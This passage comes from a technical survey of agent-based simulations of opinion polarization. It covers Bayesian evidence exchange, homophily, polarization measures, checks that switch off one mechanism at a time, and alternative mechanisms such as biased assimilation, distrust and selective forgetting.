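### When agents pass on conclusions

In Laputa, an older Bayesian model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, agents can assert or deny a single claim but cannot pass signals to each other. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) describe the model in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*. Agents occupy fixed positions in a network and occasionally receive evidence from the world. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, they assert the claim to their contacts when their belief in it exceeds 0.8, deny it when their belief is below 0.2, and otherwise say nothing. Listeners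 update both their belief in the claim and their estimate of the speaker's reliability.

Listeners in Laputa treat all speakers as independent, so they count an observation twice if two speakers rely on it. Polarization in Laputa may therefore result partly from double counting as well as from the sorting of evidence.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) separated some of these causes in *Knowledge through social networks*. They rebuilt Laputa and gave every agent a "shadow" that received the same evidence from the world but never communicated. In one version, agents assumed that every source was right 66 percent of the time. In the other, they trusted a source less when it contradicted what they already believed. Each simulation ran for 50 steps with 30, 60 or 90 agents, each with the same number of neighbors.

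Each shadow agent received the same evidence as its counterpart but did not communicate, so comparing the two groups shows that communication contributed to polarization. When trust was fixed, the shadows never polarized, but some of the communicating populations did. Belief-based trust produced some polarization even among the shadows, and combining it with communication could produce more than the two effects added together. Polarization was also more common when evidence was poor.

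Hahn and colleagues also found that communication polarized larger networks more often, but this result is harder to interpret. They counted a population as polarized if at least one agent was more than 99.9 percent sure that the claim was true and at least one was equally sure that it was false. If communication gives each agent some chance of becoming extremely confident and wrong, a larger population is more likely to contain such an agent, even if the proportion of agents in each camp is the same. Hahn and colleagues reply that the fixed-trust shadows did not polarize more in larger populations, but those shadows never polarized at all, so the comparison cannot rule out this explanation.

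These networks do not change, so the fourth link can operate only through trust. Growing confidence can similarly limit whom agents listen to. Suppose agents estimate a quantity and accept only reports within one standard deviation of their own estimate. After an agent combines its estimate with three equally precise reports, its standard deviation halves, and so does the range of views it will accept. Hearing from agents who roughly agree with it can therefore lead an agent to reject reports it would have accepted before, even if no one else's view has changed.

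### More realistic evidence

Assaad and colleagues built the NormAN framework to make simulated evidence more like real arguments. The modeler starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts make each other more or less likely. In one example, the question is whether a patient has lung cancer, and the evidence includes smoking, shortness of breath and a chest X-ray. The program fixes the true answer and generates evidence that fits it. Agents then discover some of the facts and pass them on as arguments.

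Every agent knows the whole diagram, so it can recognize when two facts partly repeat each other. For example, shortness of breath is weaker evidence of lung cancer if bronchitis already explains it. Stein and colleagues' independent signals are a special case in which facts never overlap this way.

Agents in NormAN can share randomly chosen facts, facts they heard recently, or the facts that most affect their belief. A modeler could use it to test whether the two camps survive when evidence overlaps and senders follow other rules. But NormAN's first version offers only fixed networks, so the modeler would have to add belief-based partner selection.

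### When homophily helps

In *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, Fazelpour and Rubin simulate agents who produce new evidence by repeatedly choosing between two options, as a doctor might choose between two treatments. One option succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 49.9 percent. Each agent tries the option it currently thinks is better, shares the results with its contacts and updates on theirs. An option that nobody tries produces no further evidence, so a few unlucky early results can make the whole group abandon the better one.

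Each agent belonged to one of two identity groups. In the most homophilous networks, an agent was eight times as likely to have a tie with any given member of its own group as with any given member of the other, but the total number of ties stayed about the same. Homophily did not noticeably change how often groups eventually found the better option, but it helped them find it sooner.

Homophily became harmful when agents also faced pressure to act like their own group. With slight pressure and full trust in all contacts, about 90 percent of runs succeeded in networks without homophily, compared with 60 percent in the most homophilous ones. An agent surrounded by its own group faces more pressure and may choose an option it believes is worse.

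In some runs, trust depended on similarity of belief, so agents gave more weight to evidence from contacts who had usually made the same choices. In groups of ten without identity homophily, 32 percent of these runs ended in lasting disagreement, compared with 4 percent when trust depended on identity. Fazelpour and Rubin suggest that agents with few contacts soon trusted only those who confirmed their beliefs. Larger groups did better, apparently because each agent had more contacts. In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, each agent's number of neighbors stayed the same as the network grew.

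The harm from belief-based trust is consistent with Stein and colleagues' model, where homophily based on belief makes agents less accurate. In *Talk Less to Strangers*, by contrast, homophily based on group membership could help.

Limits on communication can help for different reasons in different models. Zollman reports that when agents must search for the better option, sparse networks help with difficult problems because they keep a group from abandoning an option too early. Stein and colleagues' agents do not search, since all the evidence exists from the start. Under strong homophily, a low k helps them because it stops a mistaken group from pooling all its misleading signals, but under weak homophily it makes the population less accurate by keeping good evidence from spreading.

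## Measuring polarization and checking that the loop caused it

A modeler needs a score to compare how strongly the population polarizes in different runs, because a plot showing two camps doesn't measure this. The plot also doesn't show whether the loop caused the polarization, so the modeler needs extra runs with one link of the loop removed.

### A score for polarization

Mäs and Flache measure polarization as the standard deviation of the opinion distances between all pairs of agents. In a consensus, every distance is 0, so the score is 0. With two equal camps at -1 and +1, about half of the pairs are 0 apart and half are 2 apart. Every distance then differs from the average by about 1, so the score is about 1. Equal camps at ±0.3 score about 0.3.

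An even spread over the whole scale scores about 0.47. Its average distance is 2/3 and its average squared distance is also 2/3, so the standard deviation is √(2/3 − 4/9). Many simulations start from such a spread, so their scores start near 0.47 rather than 0. A final score of 0.5 can therefore mean almost no change in one of these runs but a large change in a run that started in agreement.

Two simpler measures are the standard deviation of the opinions themselves and the average distance between two agents' opinions. Starnini and colleagues scale both to reach 1 when agents form two equal camps at opposite ends of the opinion range. They suggest using the value for evenly spread opinions as the dividing line between consensus and polarization. The table compares the three measures.

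| Population | Standard deviation of pairwise distances | Standard deviation of opinions | Average pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal camps at ±0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Even spread | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Equal camps at ±0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% at +1, 10% at -1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Equal camps at ±1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three measures differ on whether two camps at ±0.5 are more polarized than an even spread of opinions. The pairwise standard deviation ranks the camps higher because agents within each camp agree and nobody is in between. The other two rank the even spread higher because it includes agents at the extremes. The pairwise measure suits the loop better because the loop should empty the middle, but it can mislead. A population with 99 agents at +1 and one at -1 scores 0.28, almost as much as two equal camps at ±0.3,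 so the score is only safe to interpret alongside a histogram of opinions.

Some modelers use the variance, the square of the standard deviation. It ranks populations in the same order, but an even spread scores 0.22 instead of 0.47, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Other measures require the modeler to sort opinions into groups first. Alvim, Amorim and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, use one that the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray developed:

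polarization = K Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ^(1+α) πⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|,

where πᵢ is the share of agents in group i, yᵢ is that group's position and K is a scaling constant. A higher α gives more weight to large groups. Alvim and colleagues set α to 1.6 and divide beliefs from 0 to 1 into five equal bins. Two equal camps at 0.39 and 0.41 fall into different bins and get a quarter of the maximum score. Camps at 0.41 and 0.59 share a bin and get 0, although they are nine times as far apart. Moving the bin boundaries slightly would show whether a result depends on them.

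In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of polarization, including the range of opinions, the number of groups, the distance between groups, the agreement within them and the equality of their sizes. One population can be more polarized than another in one sense and less polarized in a different sense. Suppose one population consists of two equal groups, while another has one group with half of the agents and 100 groups with 0.5 percent each. The second is far more polarized by the number of groups but less polarized by the equality of their sizes.

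In the bounded-confidence runs of Hegselmann and Krause, groups become more distinct and more uniform over time. But Bramson and colleagues point out that the range of opinions, the number of groups and the distance between groups all fall. The model therefore produces polarization in some senses but not in others.

For the evidence-exchange model, a belief p converts to the -1 to +1 scale as 2p − 1. Camps at 0.01 and 0.99 score 0.98. Camps at 0.0001 and 0.9999 score almost the same, although they are twice as far apart in log-odds. Once beliefs are near the ends, log-odds are a better measure of whether the camps are still accumulating evidence.

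### Switching off one link at a time

Each check below changes one rule and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The modified runs should use the same starting beliefs and evidence as the original runs, and should be numerous enough to compare how often two camps form.

| Change | What it stops | If the camps no longer form | If they still form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set h to 0 | Any preference for similar partners | The split needs homophily | Something else splits the population |
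| Fix partner chances at their starting values | Feedback from beliefs to contact | The split needs feedback, or stronger sorting than the run began with | The initial sorting is enough |
| Replace evidence with averaging | Reinforcement | The split needs reinforcement | The camps were there at the start, or a cut-off keeps clusters apart |

The most common check is to set h to 0, which removes homophily. Neither of the two main models then produces a lasting split. In the model by Stein and colleagues, this check is informative only at high communication capacity, because at low capacity extreme camps don't form even with strong homophily.

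In the model by Baumann and colleagues, homophily was necessary for the population to split into two camps, but not for opinions to become extreme. Starnini and colleagues describe Banisch and Shamon's extension of the argument model, in which sufficiently strong biased processing splits a population even without homophily.

Setting h to 0 removes both sorting and feedback, so it can't show whether the feedback matters. To isolate the feedback, the program can use the starting beliefs to calculate each agent's chance of choosing each partner, then keep those chances fixed for the whole run. Agents still favor partners who were similar at the start, but they no longer interact less as their beliefs diverge.

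In Mäs and Flache's illustrative run, all 100 agents started with an opinion of 0, so every pair had a similarity of 1. Fixing the chances of choosing each partner at that point would keep all partners equally likely, which is the same as setting h to 0. Under the model's rules, the run could then end only in consensus. The split therefore depended on partner choice changing along with opinions.

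In the evidence-exchange model, agents start with different beliefs, so fixing the chances would preserve some sorting. At h = 10, with signals of average quality, an agent whose first signal was wrong would hear from the other group in about 17 percent of its meetings. Only about 1 percent of such agents would go 25 meetings without hearing from that group. Under the normal rule, contact almost stops once the groups are far apart in belief. Fixing the chances should therefore prevent a lasting split when agents can pass on many signals at once.

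If the camps do disappear, the cause could be weak sorting rather than the missing feedback. Sorting normally gets stronger during a run, but fixed chances hold it at its starting level, which may be too weak to produce camps. The modeler can test for this by raising h in the fixed-chance runs until the share of same-side meetings matches the average in the normal runs. If camps still don't form, the missing feedback is the cause.

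The closest published comparisons, between fixed and changing networks, show that camps can persist without feedback. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2019 model by Banisch and Olbrich in which agents become more convinced of an opinion when their neighbors express it too. On a fixed network, clearly separated communities moved to opposite sides. A modeler who finds two camps on such a network can attribute them to sorting and reinforcement, but not to the full loop.

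If agents average beliefs instead of using evidence, the model keeps partner selection and feedback but loses reinforcement. Alvim and colleagues studied a similar case mathematically, in which agents average the beliefs of those who influence them. Agents give less weight to beliefs further from their own, using the same similarity score as Stein and colleagues. Alvim and colleagues proved that if every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, polarization always disappears unless all agents start with beliefs of exactly 0 or 1.

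The case of two agents that fully influence each other illustrates the proof, because this rule squares the gap between them at every step. A gap of 0.98 becomes 0.96, 0.92, 0.85, 0.72, 0.52, 0.27 and then 0.08. A gap of 1 stays at 1, so the theorem excludes that starting point.

While planning their experiment, Mäs and Flache simulated the same meetings under two models, opinion averaging and argument exchange. Four agents started with an opinion of -0.33 and four with +0.33. Each met three like-minded partners and then four from the other side. Under averaging, opinions did not change in the first three rounds and then converged. Under argument exchange, the two groups moved apart in the first three rounds and then back together, based on averages over 500 runs. The order of meetings was the same in both models, so the early divergence came from what the agents exchanged.

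Averaging removes both the tendency of agreement to strengthen a leaning and the random swaps that let opinions drift in the standard argument model. To tell these effects apart, the program can record how an agent's distance from neutral changes after each meeting with someone on the same side. The average change should be positive in the evidence-exchange model, at least while agents still have new signals to share. In the argument model it should be close to zero or slightly negative, which would confirm that opinions are drifting.

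### Whether the split lasts

A split may depend on a rule that no real population follows perfectly. Mäs and Flache showed this with a bounded-confidence model in which agents influenced each other only if their opinions were within 20 percent of the opinion scale. When they gave agents further apart a 1 percent chance of influencing each other anyway, clusters still formed, but they slowly drew together until everyone agreed. According to Bramson and colleagues, the cultural differences in Axelrod's model also disappear if traits occasionally change at random.

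A full split in the argument-exchange model is an absorbing state only as long as no counterargument enters from outside. Suppose 20 agents with six arguments each have split into two equal camps, and one agent at +1 learns an outside argument against its position. It moves to +0.67 and can now choose partners from the other camp, which it does in 0.9 percent of its meetings at h = 3 but in only about 3 in a million at h = 8. Adding outside counterarguments to the program at a low rate would show which splits persist.

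In the evidence-exchange model, beliefs get very close to 0 and 1 but never reach them, so the chance of contact never falls to zero. Two camps with different evidence can therefore last a long time, but not forever. The next table shows how often messages pass between 50 agents with a belief of 0.99 and 50 with a belief of 0.01 if every agent picks one partner per step.

| h | Picks that cross between camps | Average wait for a crossing anywhere in the population |
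|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Half a step |
| 2 | 0.04% | 25 steps |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 1,200 steps |
| 4 | 0.00002% | 61,000 steps |

A single crossing can have a large effect. If an agent at 0.01 receives ten new signals of average quality for the other answer, its belief rises to 0.28. At h = 2, its chance of picking someone from the other camp next time increases from 0.04 to about 14 percent. Because it never forgets a signal, it can also pass the new ones to its own side. So two camps are unlikely to last at h = 2 when agents can share ten signals at a time, despite the low crossing rate.

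This makes the stopping rule important. A program that stops after 1,000 steps without a change of side would end about 44 percent of the runs at h = 3 before a single message had crossed between the sides. A simple check is to continue a sample of runs for ten times as long. If the share of populations that are still split keeps falling, the split is temporary, and the modeler should report how long it lasts in updates per agent. Recording each run's highest polarization score as well as its final one, as Mäs and Flache did, lets the modeler detect splits that have already disappeared.

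When agents replace their ties, a split can be unstable for a less obvious reason. Wang, Liu and Wu (2025), in *The stability of bi-polarization on dynamical directed graphs*, model agents who are for, neutral or against. Agents can adopt the opinion of someone they follow, but those at opposite extremes don't influence each other. Ties between agents who agree last longer than ties between a neutral agent and an extreme one. In this model, two camps are stable if and only if

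½(L₀ + L₂) > L₁,

where L₀ is the average lifetime of a tie between agents who agree, L₁ that of a tie between a neutral and an extreme agent, and L₂ that of a tie between opposite extremes.

The split is stable with lifetimes of 5, 1.7 and 3.3 steps for L₀, L₁ and L₂, but not with lifetimes of 5, 3.3 and 1.1, even though agents drop their opponents much faster in the second case. In this model, opponents don't influence each other, but a tie to a neutral agent can make an extreme agent moderate. Agents that drop opponents quickly may replace them with neutral agents. The result applies to very large populations whose ties change much faster than their opinions, and it would not hold if opponents could persuade each other.

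Population size can also change the outcome. Bramson and colleagues report that Axelrod's model produces the most separate cultures on a grid of 15 by 15 agents. The average number of cultures falls to about five on a 50-by-50 grid and about two on a 100-by-100 grid, because agents in a large population usually have someone nearby who shares a trait with them.

Large populations of Bayesian agents can also create a numerical problem. If 1,000 agents sort themselves completely and pool their signals, one camp's belief comes so close to 1 that a computer using standard precision rounds it to exactly 1. The other camp's belief is so close to 0 that the calculated similarity between the camps is exactly 0. The camps then never meet again, so rounding makes a long-lived split permanent. Calculating similarity from log-odds avoids this.

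Finally, the modeler should start some runs in agreement, some with an even spread of opinions and some with two camps already in place. If, under the same settings, the runs that start in agreement end in consensus and those that start with two camps stay split, the outcome depends on the starting opinions. Wang and colleagues found this dependence: whenever their condition for a stable split holds, a neutral consensus is stable too.

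A temporary split can still be worth studying. Bramson and colleagues note that real societies are not in equilibrium, so there is little reason to expect their opinions to resemble a model's final state. A split that lasts for thousands of updates per agent may be relevant to a dispute that people discuss for a few years, if the modeler can estimate how many conversations an update represents.

### Echo chambers as a cause or a by-product

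Starnini and colleagues argue from models that echo chambers and polarization tend to occur together because the same simpler mechanisms produce both. In models that combine homophily with directional updating, agents come to hear mostly their own side while the sides grow more extreme. The term "echo chamber" describes the resulting pattern of contact, not an additional force, so a run that shows both echo chambers and polarization does not show that the first caused the second.

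The run that starts in complete agreement fits this argument well. It begins with no camps or differences in opinion for an echo chamber to reflect. The camps and the differences both develop from the same two rules, one for choosing partners and one for exchanging arguments. Baumann and colleagues likewise present reinforcement between similar agents as a possible source of both.

Empirical studies also have not settled whether echo chambers cause polarization or result from it. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) reports that nearly a third of the studies it covers identify polarization as an effect of echo chambers. But most work on the relationship is correlational, so it cannot show which came first or whether something else caused both. *Social Physics* (2026) recommends measuring opinions, identity, network structure, exposure to content and institutional context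 together.

The effect of an echo chamber can reverse if agents don't always conform to each other. *Impact of independence on polarization of opinions* (2019) discusses a model of two tightly connected groups whose agents sometimes conform to others and sometimes do the opposite. Its results suggest that echo chambers may reduce polarization because they limit exposure to different opinions.

The joint-product argument is convincing about how the two patterns arise, but breaking up an echo chamber could still have an effect. A modeler can test this by letting two camps form and then setting h to 0. In the argument-exchange model, agents from opposite camps would start exchanging arguments again, and the population would eventually reach consensus. In Baumann and colleagues' model, the population should end up on one side. In both models, one-sided contact keeps the camps apart once they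 exist, even though the camps and the one-sided contact developed together.

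## Ruling out other mechanisms that split a population

Researchers can find out what split a simulated population by switching off one link at a time, but they can't do this with a real population. Several mechanisms besides the loop also produce two opposed camps. Most of them don't require a preference for like-minded partners, and homophily weakens one of them. The final camps can look identical, but the mechanisms lead to different outcomes when opponents meet, when everyone hears the same evidence, or when people don't know who supplied the evidence.

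### Negative influence

In a simple version of negative influence, the gap between two agents decides whether they attract or repel each other:

change in xᵢ = μ(1 − |xⱼ − xᵢ|)(xⱼ − xᵢ).

On the scale from -1 to +1, two agents attract each other if their opinions differ by less than 1 and repel each other if they differ by more. With μ = 0.5, agents at -0.4 and +0.4 move to -0.32 and +0.32 when they meet, but agents at -0.6 and +0.6 move to -0.72 and +0.72. Agents with the same opinion have no effect on each other.

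The split therefore comes from meetings between the camps, which homophily makes rare. With two equal camps at ±0.6, half of all meetings are between the camps when partners are chosen at random, but only 2.5 percent are at h = 4. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) cites a finding by Mäs and Bischofberger that a mix of attraction and repulsion can polarize a population, but not when agents prefer similar partners. According to *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, models that represent the personalization of feeds as homophily reach completely different conclusions with argument exchange than with negative influence.

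Changing the order in which groups meet directly tests argument exchange against negative influence. When two opposed groups talk first among themselves and then with each other, argument exchange can widen the gap between them and then narrow it, as in the simulations Mäs and Flache ran to plan their experiment. Under negative influence, the gap stays the same in the first phase and widens in the second. If the opposed groups talk with each other first, the gap immediately narrows under argument exchange and widens under negative influence.

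Groups that start at ±0.33, as in those simulations, would attract each other under the rule above. For this test to work, a researcher would have to start the groups farther apart or give them another reason to dislike each other.

### Biased processing in an averaging model

Agents can also move apart because they weigh what they hear by what they already believe. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, added this bias to DeGroot's averaging model. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and agent i updates by

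xᵢ(t+1) = [wxᵢ + xᵢᵇs] / [w + xᵢᵇs + (1 − xᵢ)ᵇ(d − s)],

where all opinions on the right are those at step t. Here w is the weight the agent gives its own opinion, s is the weighted sum of its neighbors' opinions, and d is the sum of those weights. The agent multiplies its neighbors' support for position 1 by its own support for that position, raised to the power b, and treats their support for position 0 in the same way. With b = 0, the rule reduces to averaging.

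Suppose an agent at 0.7 gives its own opinion no separate weight (w = 0), and its neighbors average 0.5. Its next opinion is 0.50 with a bias of b = 0, 0.60 with b = 0.5, 0.70 with b = 1 and 0.84 with b = 2. Only a bias above 1 makes the agent more extreme after hearing a balanced mix. At b = 1, the bias works like Fu and Zhang's rule for accepting arguments.

A strongly biased agent can move against the majority of what it hears. When b = 2 and its surroundings stay fixed at 0.6, an agent that starts above 0.4 ends at 1, while one that starts below 0.4 ends at 0.

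To find out when a population splits, Dandekar and colleagues placed agents on two islands of equal size. One island starts at an opinion above 0.5 and the other equally far below it. The degree of homophily, H, is the density of ties within islands divided by the density of ties between them, and it is greater than 1. With w = 0, there are three possible outcomes:

- If b is at least 1, the islands move to 1 and 0.
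- If b is below 1 but at least 2/(H + 1), they settle at two different opinions short of the ends.
- If b is below 2/(H + 1), everyone ends at 0.5.

Dandekar and colleagues use "polarization" only for an increase in disagreement, which can also occur in the second outcome. With H = 3 and b = 0.7, the update rule has an equilibrium at opinions of about 0.97 and 0.03. Islands that started at 0.6 and 0.4 would have moved far apart, so a bias below 1 can polarize a population if homophily is strong enough. With b above 1, two equal and opposite camps polarize even without homophily, because random neighbors average 0.5 and each agent moves further toward its own side.

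The paper concludes that homophily "alone, without biased assimilation, is not sufficient to polarize society". Its proof covers only agents that average their neighbors' opinions, not agents that exchange arguments or signals, and Mäs and Flache's unbiased agents are a counterexample to the general claim. The proof also measures disagreement only across ties, so two opposed camps with few ties between them score low.

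Dandekar and colleagues also found that a recommender's filtering can be polarizing even when users are unbiased. In their model, users own red and blue books, and a recommender is polarizing if the books a user accepts are more one-sided than those the user already owns. An algorithm that always suggested the most relevant book was polarizing even for users who were equally willing to accept either color. Two algorithms that started from a randomly chosen book the user owned were polarizing only for biased users.

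### Biased acceptance of arguments

Banisch and Shamon, in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, applied the bias to individual arguments. Their agents know four arguments for a position and four against it, and believe or reject each one. An opinion o is the number of supporting arguments believed minus the number of opposing ones, so it runs from -4 to +4. At each step, the program pairs all agents at random, and one agent in each pair tells the other whether it believes a randomly chosen argument. If this is new to the receiver, it adopts the sender's view with probability

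p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βov)),

where v is +1 if the change would make the receiver more favorable and -1 if it would make it less so. The parameter β is the strength of the bias. At β = 0.5, an agent with an opinion of +2 accepts a favorable change 73 percent of the time and an unfavorable one 27 percent of the time. A neutral agent accepts both half the time.

A thought experiment with one agent explains when this bias can split a population. If the agent hears all eight arguments, its opinion changes on average by

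2 tanh(βo/2) − o/2.

The first term is the effect of the bias. The second is the moderating effect of balanced information, since an agent with a clear leaning has more opposing arguments left to adopt. For opinions near zero, tanh(βo/2) is about βo/2, so the sum is about (β − 0.5)o. The agent therefore becomes more moderate if β is below 0.5 and moves away from neutral if β is above 0.5. At an opinion of +2, the average change is -0.24 with β = 0.4 and +0.33 with β = 0.8.

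Populations also start to split at the same value, β = 0.5. Banisch and Shamon ran 100 simulations with 100 agents at each setting and called a population polarized when the extreme agents on each side outnumbered the moderates. No run polarized below 0.5, one polarized for five steps at exactly 0.5, and all polarized above 0.8. The splits lasted several hundred steps at 0.8 and several thousand above 1, but eventually one side gained a majority by chance and drew in everyone else.

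A weaker bias instead carried the whole population quickly to one end of the scale. Agreement took about 5,000 steps on average without bias but fewer than 500 with β at 0.25 or more. A group that rapidly agrees on an extreme position may therefore have a bias too weak to split it.

Banisch and Wessels (2024), in *Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias*, later explained these results with a simpler model. A mean-field analysis replaces individual agents with a few groups and follows the average change in each. With opinions rescaled to run from -1 to +1 and β in its original units, the expected change in agent i after hearing agent j is proportional to

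(oⱼ − oᵢ) + tanh(2βoᵢ)(1 − oᵢoⱼ).

Under biased processing, the change in an agent's opinion has two parts. The first averages the agent's opinion with its partner's, and the second pushes the agent further toward the side it already favors. When two partners share an opinion, the first part is zero and only the push remains. This push is the reinforcement that the standard argument-exchange model lacks.

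According to the analysis, when two equal camps meet at random, a split becomes possible at β = 0.5 in the original units but remains unstable until about 0.65, because any small imbalance tips the population to one side. Above that second value, the split lasts indefinitely in the simplified model, but chance can still end it in the full model.

The equations can also include homophily, through the share of meetings that cross between the camps. Solving them with this share cut from a half to a quarter gives a stable split once β reaches about 0.35, instead of 0.65. Homophily also lowered the bias needed for a split in Banisch and Shamon's simulations, even when it only prevented contact between agents at exactly opposite ends. That restriction also made a complete split permanent.

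A researcher can tell biased processing from the loop by giving people a balanced set of arguments to read alone. Strong bias makes them more extreme without any conversation. Under the loop, people become more extreme because they hear one-sided arguments, so a balanced set should moderate them.

### Learning from approval

A person may also grow more certain of an opinion just because others approve of it. In Banisch and Olbrich's social feedback model, agents choose which of two opinions to express and keep a private value for each. The value of the expressed opinion rises when a neighbor agrees and falls when a neighbor disagrees. Agents do not exchange arguments or choose partners by opinion.

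If agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as -1, an agent that shares its opinion with six of its ten neighbors receives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2, for expressing it. The other opinion would earn -0.2, so the agent keeps its own even though four neighbors disagree. If eight neighbors shared its opinion, the average reward would be +0.6 and its conviction would be stronger.

Two camps can last on a connected network if each is cohesive, meaning that enough of its members' ties are to one another. Banisch and Olbrich stress that the boundary between camps, unlike those in Axelrod's model, survives random disturbances. An agent at the edge of a camp may occasionally try the other opinion, but it learns from its neighbors' reactions to switch back.

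Social feedback needs a network divided into groups to split a population, but the division can come from geography or family instead of a preference for agreement. Ten people who say only "I agree" should strengthen a speaker's conviction under social feedback but not under argument exchange, because they give the speaker no new argument. Someone who silently reads a new argument should change under argument exchange but not under social feedback, because that person has expressed nothing for others to reward.

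### Distrust of people who disagree

In the loop, agents rarely hear the other side's evidence, but a population can also split when agents hear that evidence and don't believe it. O'Connor and Weatherall modeled this second mechanism in *Scientific Polarization* (2017), using scientists who share all their results with one another. Their example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients but distrust each other's evidence.

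The agents choose between two actions. They all know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B is slightly better, but agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Those who think B is better test it repeatedly and report the results. The others use A and produce no new information.

Agents update by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. It averages the belief an agent would hold if the report were true and the belief it would hold if the report were false, weighted by how far it trusts the report. That trust falls as the gap d between the two agents' beliefs grows:

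trust in the report = 1 − min(1, md)(1 − P(E)),

where P(E) is the probability the agent gave to the reported result beforehand, and m sets how quickly distrust grows. Suppose an agent believes that B is better with probability 0.3 and considers a certain favorable result 50 percent likely. Its belief would be 0.4 if the result were certain and 0.2 if it were certainly false. With m = 2, its reaction depends on who reports the result.

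| Reporter's belief | Trust in the report | Agent's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The agent ignores the report when the gap is 0.5 or more. In another version, trust keeps falling beyond that point, so the last reporter would lower the agent's belief to 0.26. This is a form of negative influence in which agents react against evidence.

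Distrust reinforces itself. O'Connor and Weatherall describe two agents with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.3 who both hear evidence favoring B. The first moves to 0.88, and the second, who is more suspicious, moves only to 0.45. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has widened from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second agent will trust the next report even less.

Without distrust, every run ended in consensus. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in a stable split, 40 percent in agreement on the truth and 10 percent in agreement on the falsehood. A stable split requires m above 1, so that some agents ignore each other completely. At m = 1, everyone eventually agreed, but took two to three times as long as without distrust.

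Their definition of a split is broad enough to include runs with a single dissenter. When agents merely ignore distrusted reports, the doubters stop at various beliefs below 0.5. They get close to 0 only in the version where agents react against distrusted evidence.

Agents in this model do not choose their partners, but similarity of belief still determines who influences whom. A record of contacts would show complete mixing. Hiding the source of a result would reveal distrust. People who reject a result from an opponent should accept it when no name is attached, while people divided by their choice of partners should respond to it in both cases because it is new to them.

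In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor extended the model to agents who hold beliefs on two or three unrelated questions and trust each other according to their overall similarity. Beliefs on the different questions still became correlated. Very strong distrust weakened the correlation because the population split into a separate camp for each combination of beliefs. In Banisch and Olbrich's argument model, beliefs on two issues became correlated because some arguments applied to both. A correlation between issues that share no arguments therefore points toward distrust, although choosing partners by overall similarity might also produce it.

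The writer Zack Davis rebuilt this model in Python with a simpler formula for trust. In one run, 200 agents considered three questions for 20 rounds. Some reached the truth on all three, while the rest formed factions that were each wrong about at least one. The replication supports the main result and shows it doesn't depend on the exact trust formula.

Weatherall and O'Connor call the agents' strategy defensible for an individual but harmful to the community. Davis disagreed with this interpretation, arguing that the agents misjudge each other's trustworthiness. They treat those who disagree with them as sources of misleading evidence, even though every agent in the model reports honestly.

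Within the model, this objection holds because agents who trusted every report would do better. It is harder to apply outside the model, where people can't directly observe who is honest. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that distrust can help when some sources spread falsehoods. Blaming a real split on misplaced distrust therefore requires evidence of how reliable each side's reports are. The agents' error is the opposite of the one in Stein and colleagues' model, where agents trust a filtered sample too much.

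### Forgetting the other side's reasons

People can hear and accept every argument but remember only those that fit their views. In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018) simulated 50 agents who could each remember seven of 500 possible reasons. Reasons differed in weight, and most were weak. At each step, a random agent shared one of its reasons with the whole group, so agents did not select partners.

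The result depended on which reason agents forgot when they had eight. Groups whose agents forgot one at random came to share the same seven after about 3,600 steps on average, and groups whose agents forgot the weakest did so after about 800. In a third set of 1,000 groups, agents worked out which side all eight reasons favored, then forgot the weakest reason against that side. Of these groups, 45 ended up agreeing on a view. The rest generally split into two camps that grew further apart, and in more than 71 percent of the splits the smaller camp contained at least a fifth of the agents.

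This rule makes it very hard to change an agent's mind. Suppose all seven of its reasons support one side, with a total weight of 12. An opposing reason of weight 3 reduces the balance to 9, so the agent still favors the same side and forgets the new reason. Four such reasons would cancel the original 12, but the agent never holds them at the same time. Only a single reason heavier than 12 could change its mind, and about six reasons in a million are that heavy in these simulations.

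Singer and colleagues defend the rule as rational. Suppose an agent can remember four reasons and holds two for a claim, with weights of 6 and 7, and two against it, with weights of 6 and 8. It rejects the claim by 1 point. A new supporting reason of weight 5 would put it 4 points in favor. If the agent now forgets its weakest reason, it loses the new one and rejects the claim again, even though the five reasons together support it. Forgetting the weaker opposing reason avoids this. The defense is reasonable for one decision, but an agent that applies the rule repeatedly ignores how much opposing evidence it has heard in total.

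Outside information affects selective forgetting differently from the loop of choosing like-minded partners. In the forgetting model, when every agent also received a random reason from the world at each step, none of the 1,000 groups agreed, and the camps became more extreme. In Mäs and Flache's partner-choice model, by contrast, outside counterarguments can reopen contact between the camps. A written list of all the reasons should also help people who forget selectively, because it lets them weigh the opposing reasons together.

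### First reports and cascades

Two further mechanisms can divide people without making anyone more extreme. One is preference for belief, the tendency to accept what someone tells us unless we already have a reason not to. Suppose nobody has a view on whether foreign interference decided an election. Some people first hear that it did, believe it, and tell friends who have no view yet. Others first hear that it didn't, and do the same. Each group then rejects the other's claim because it conflicts with what they now believe.

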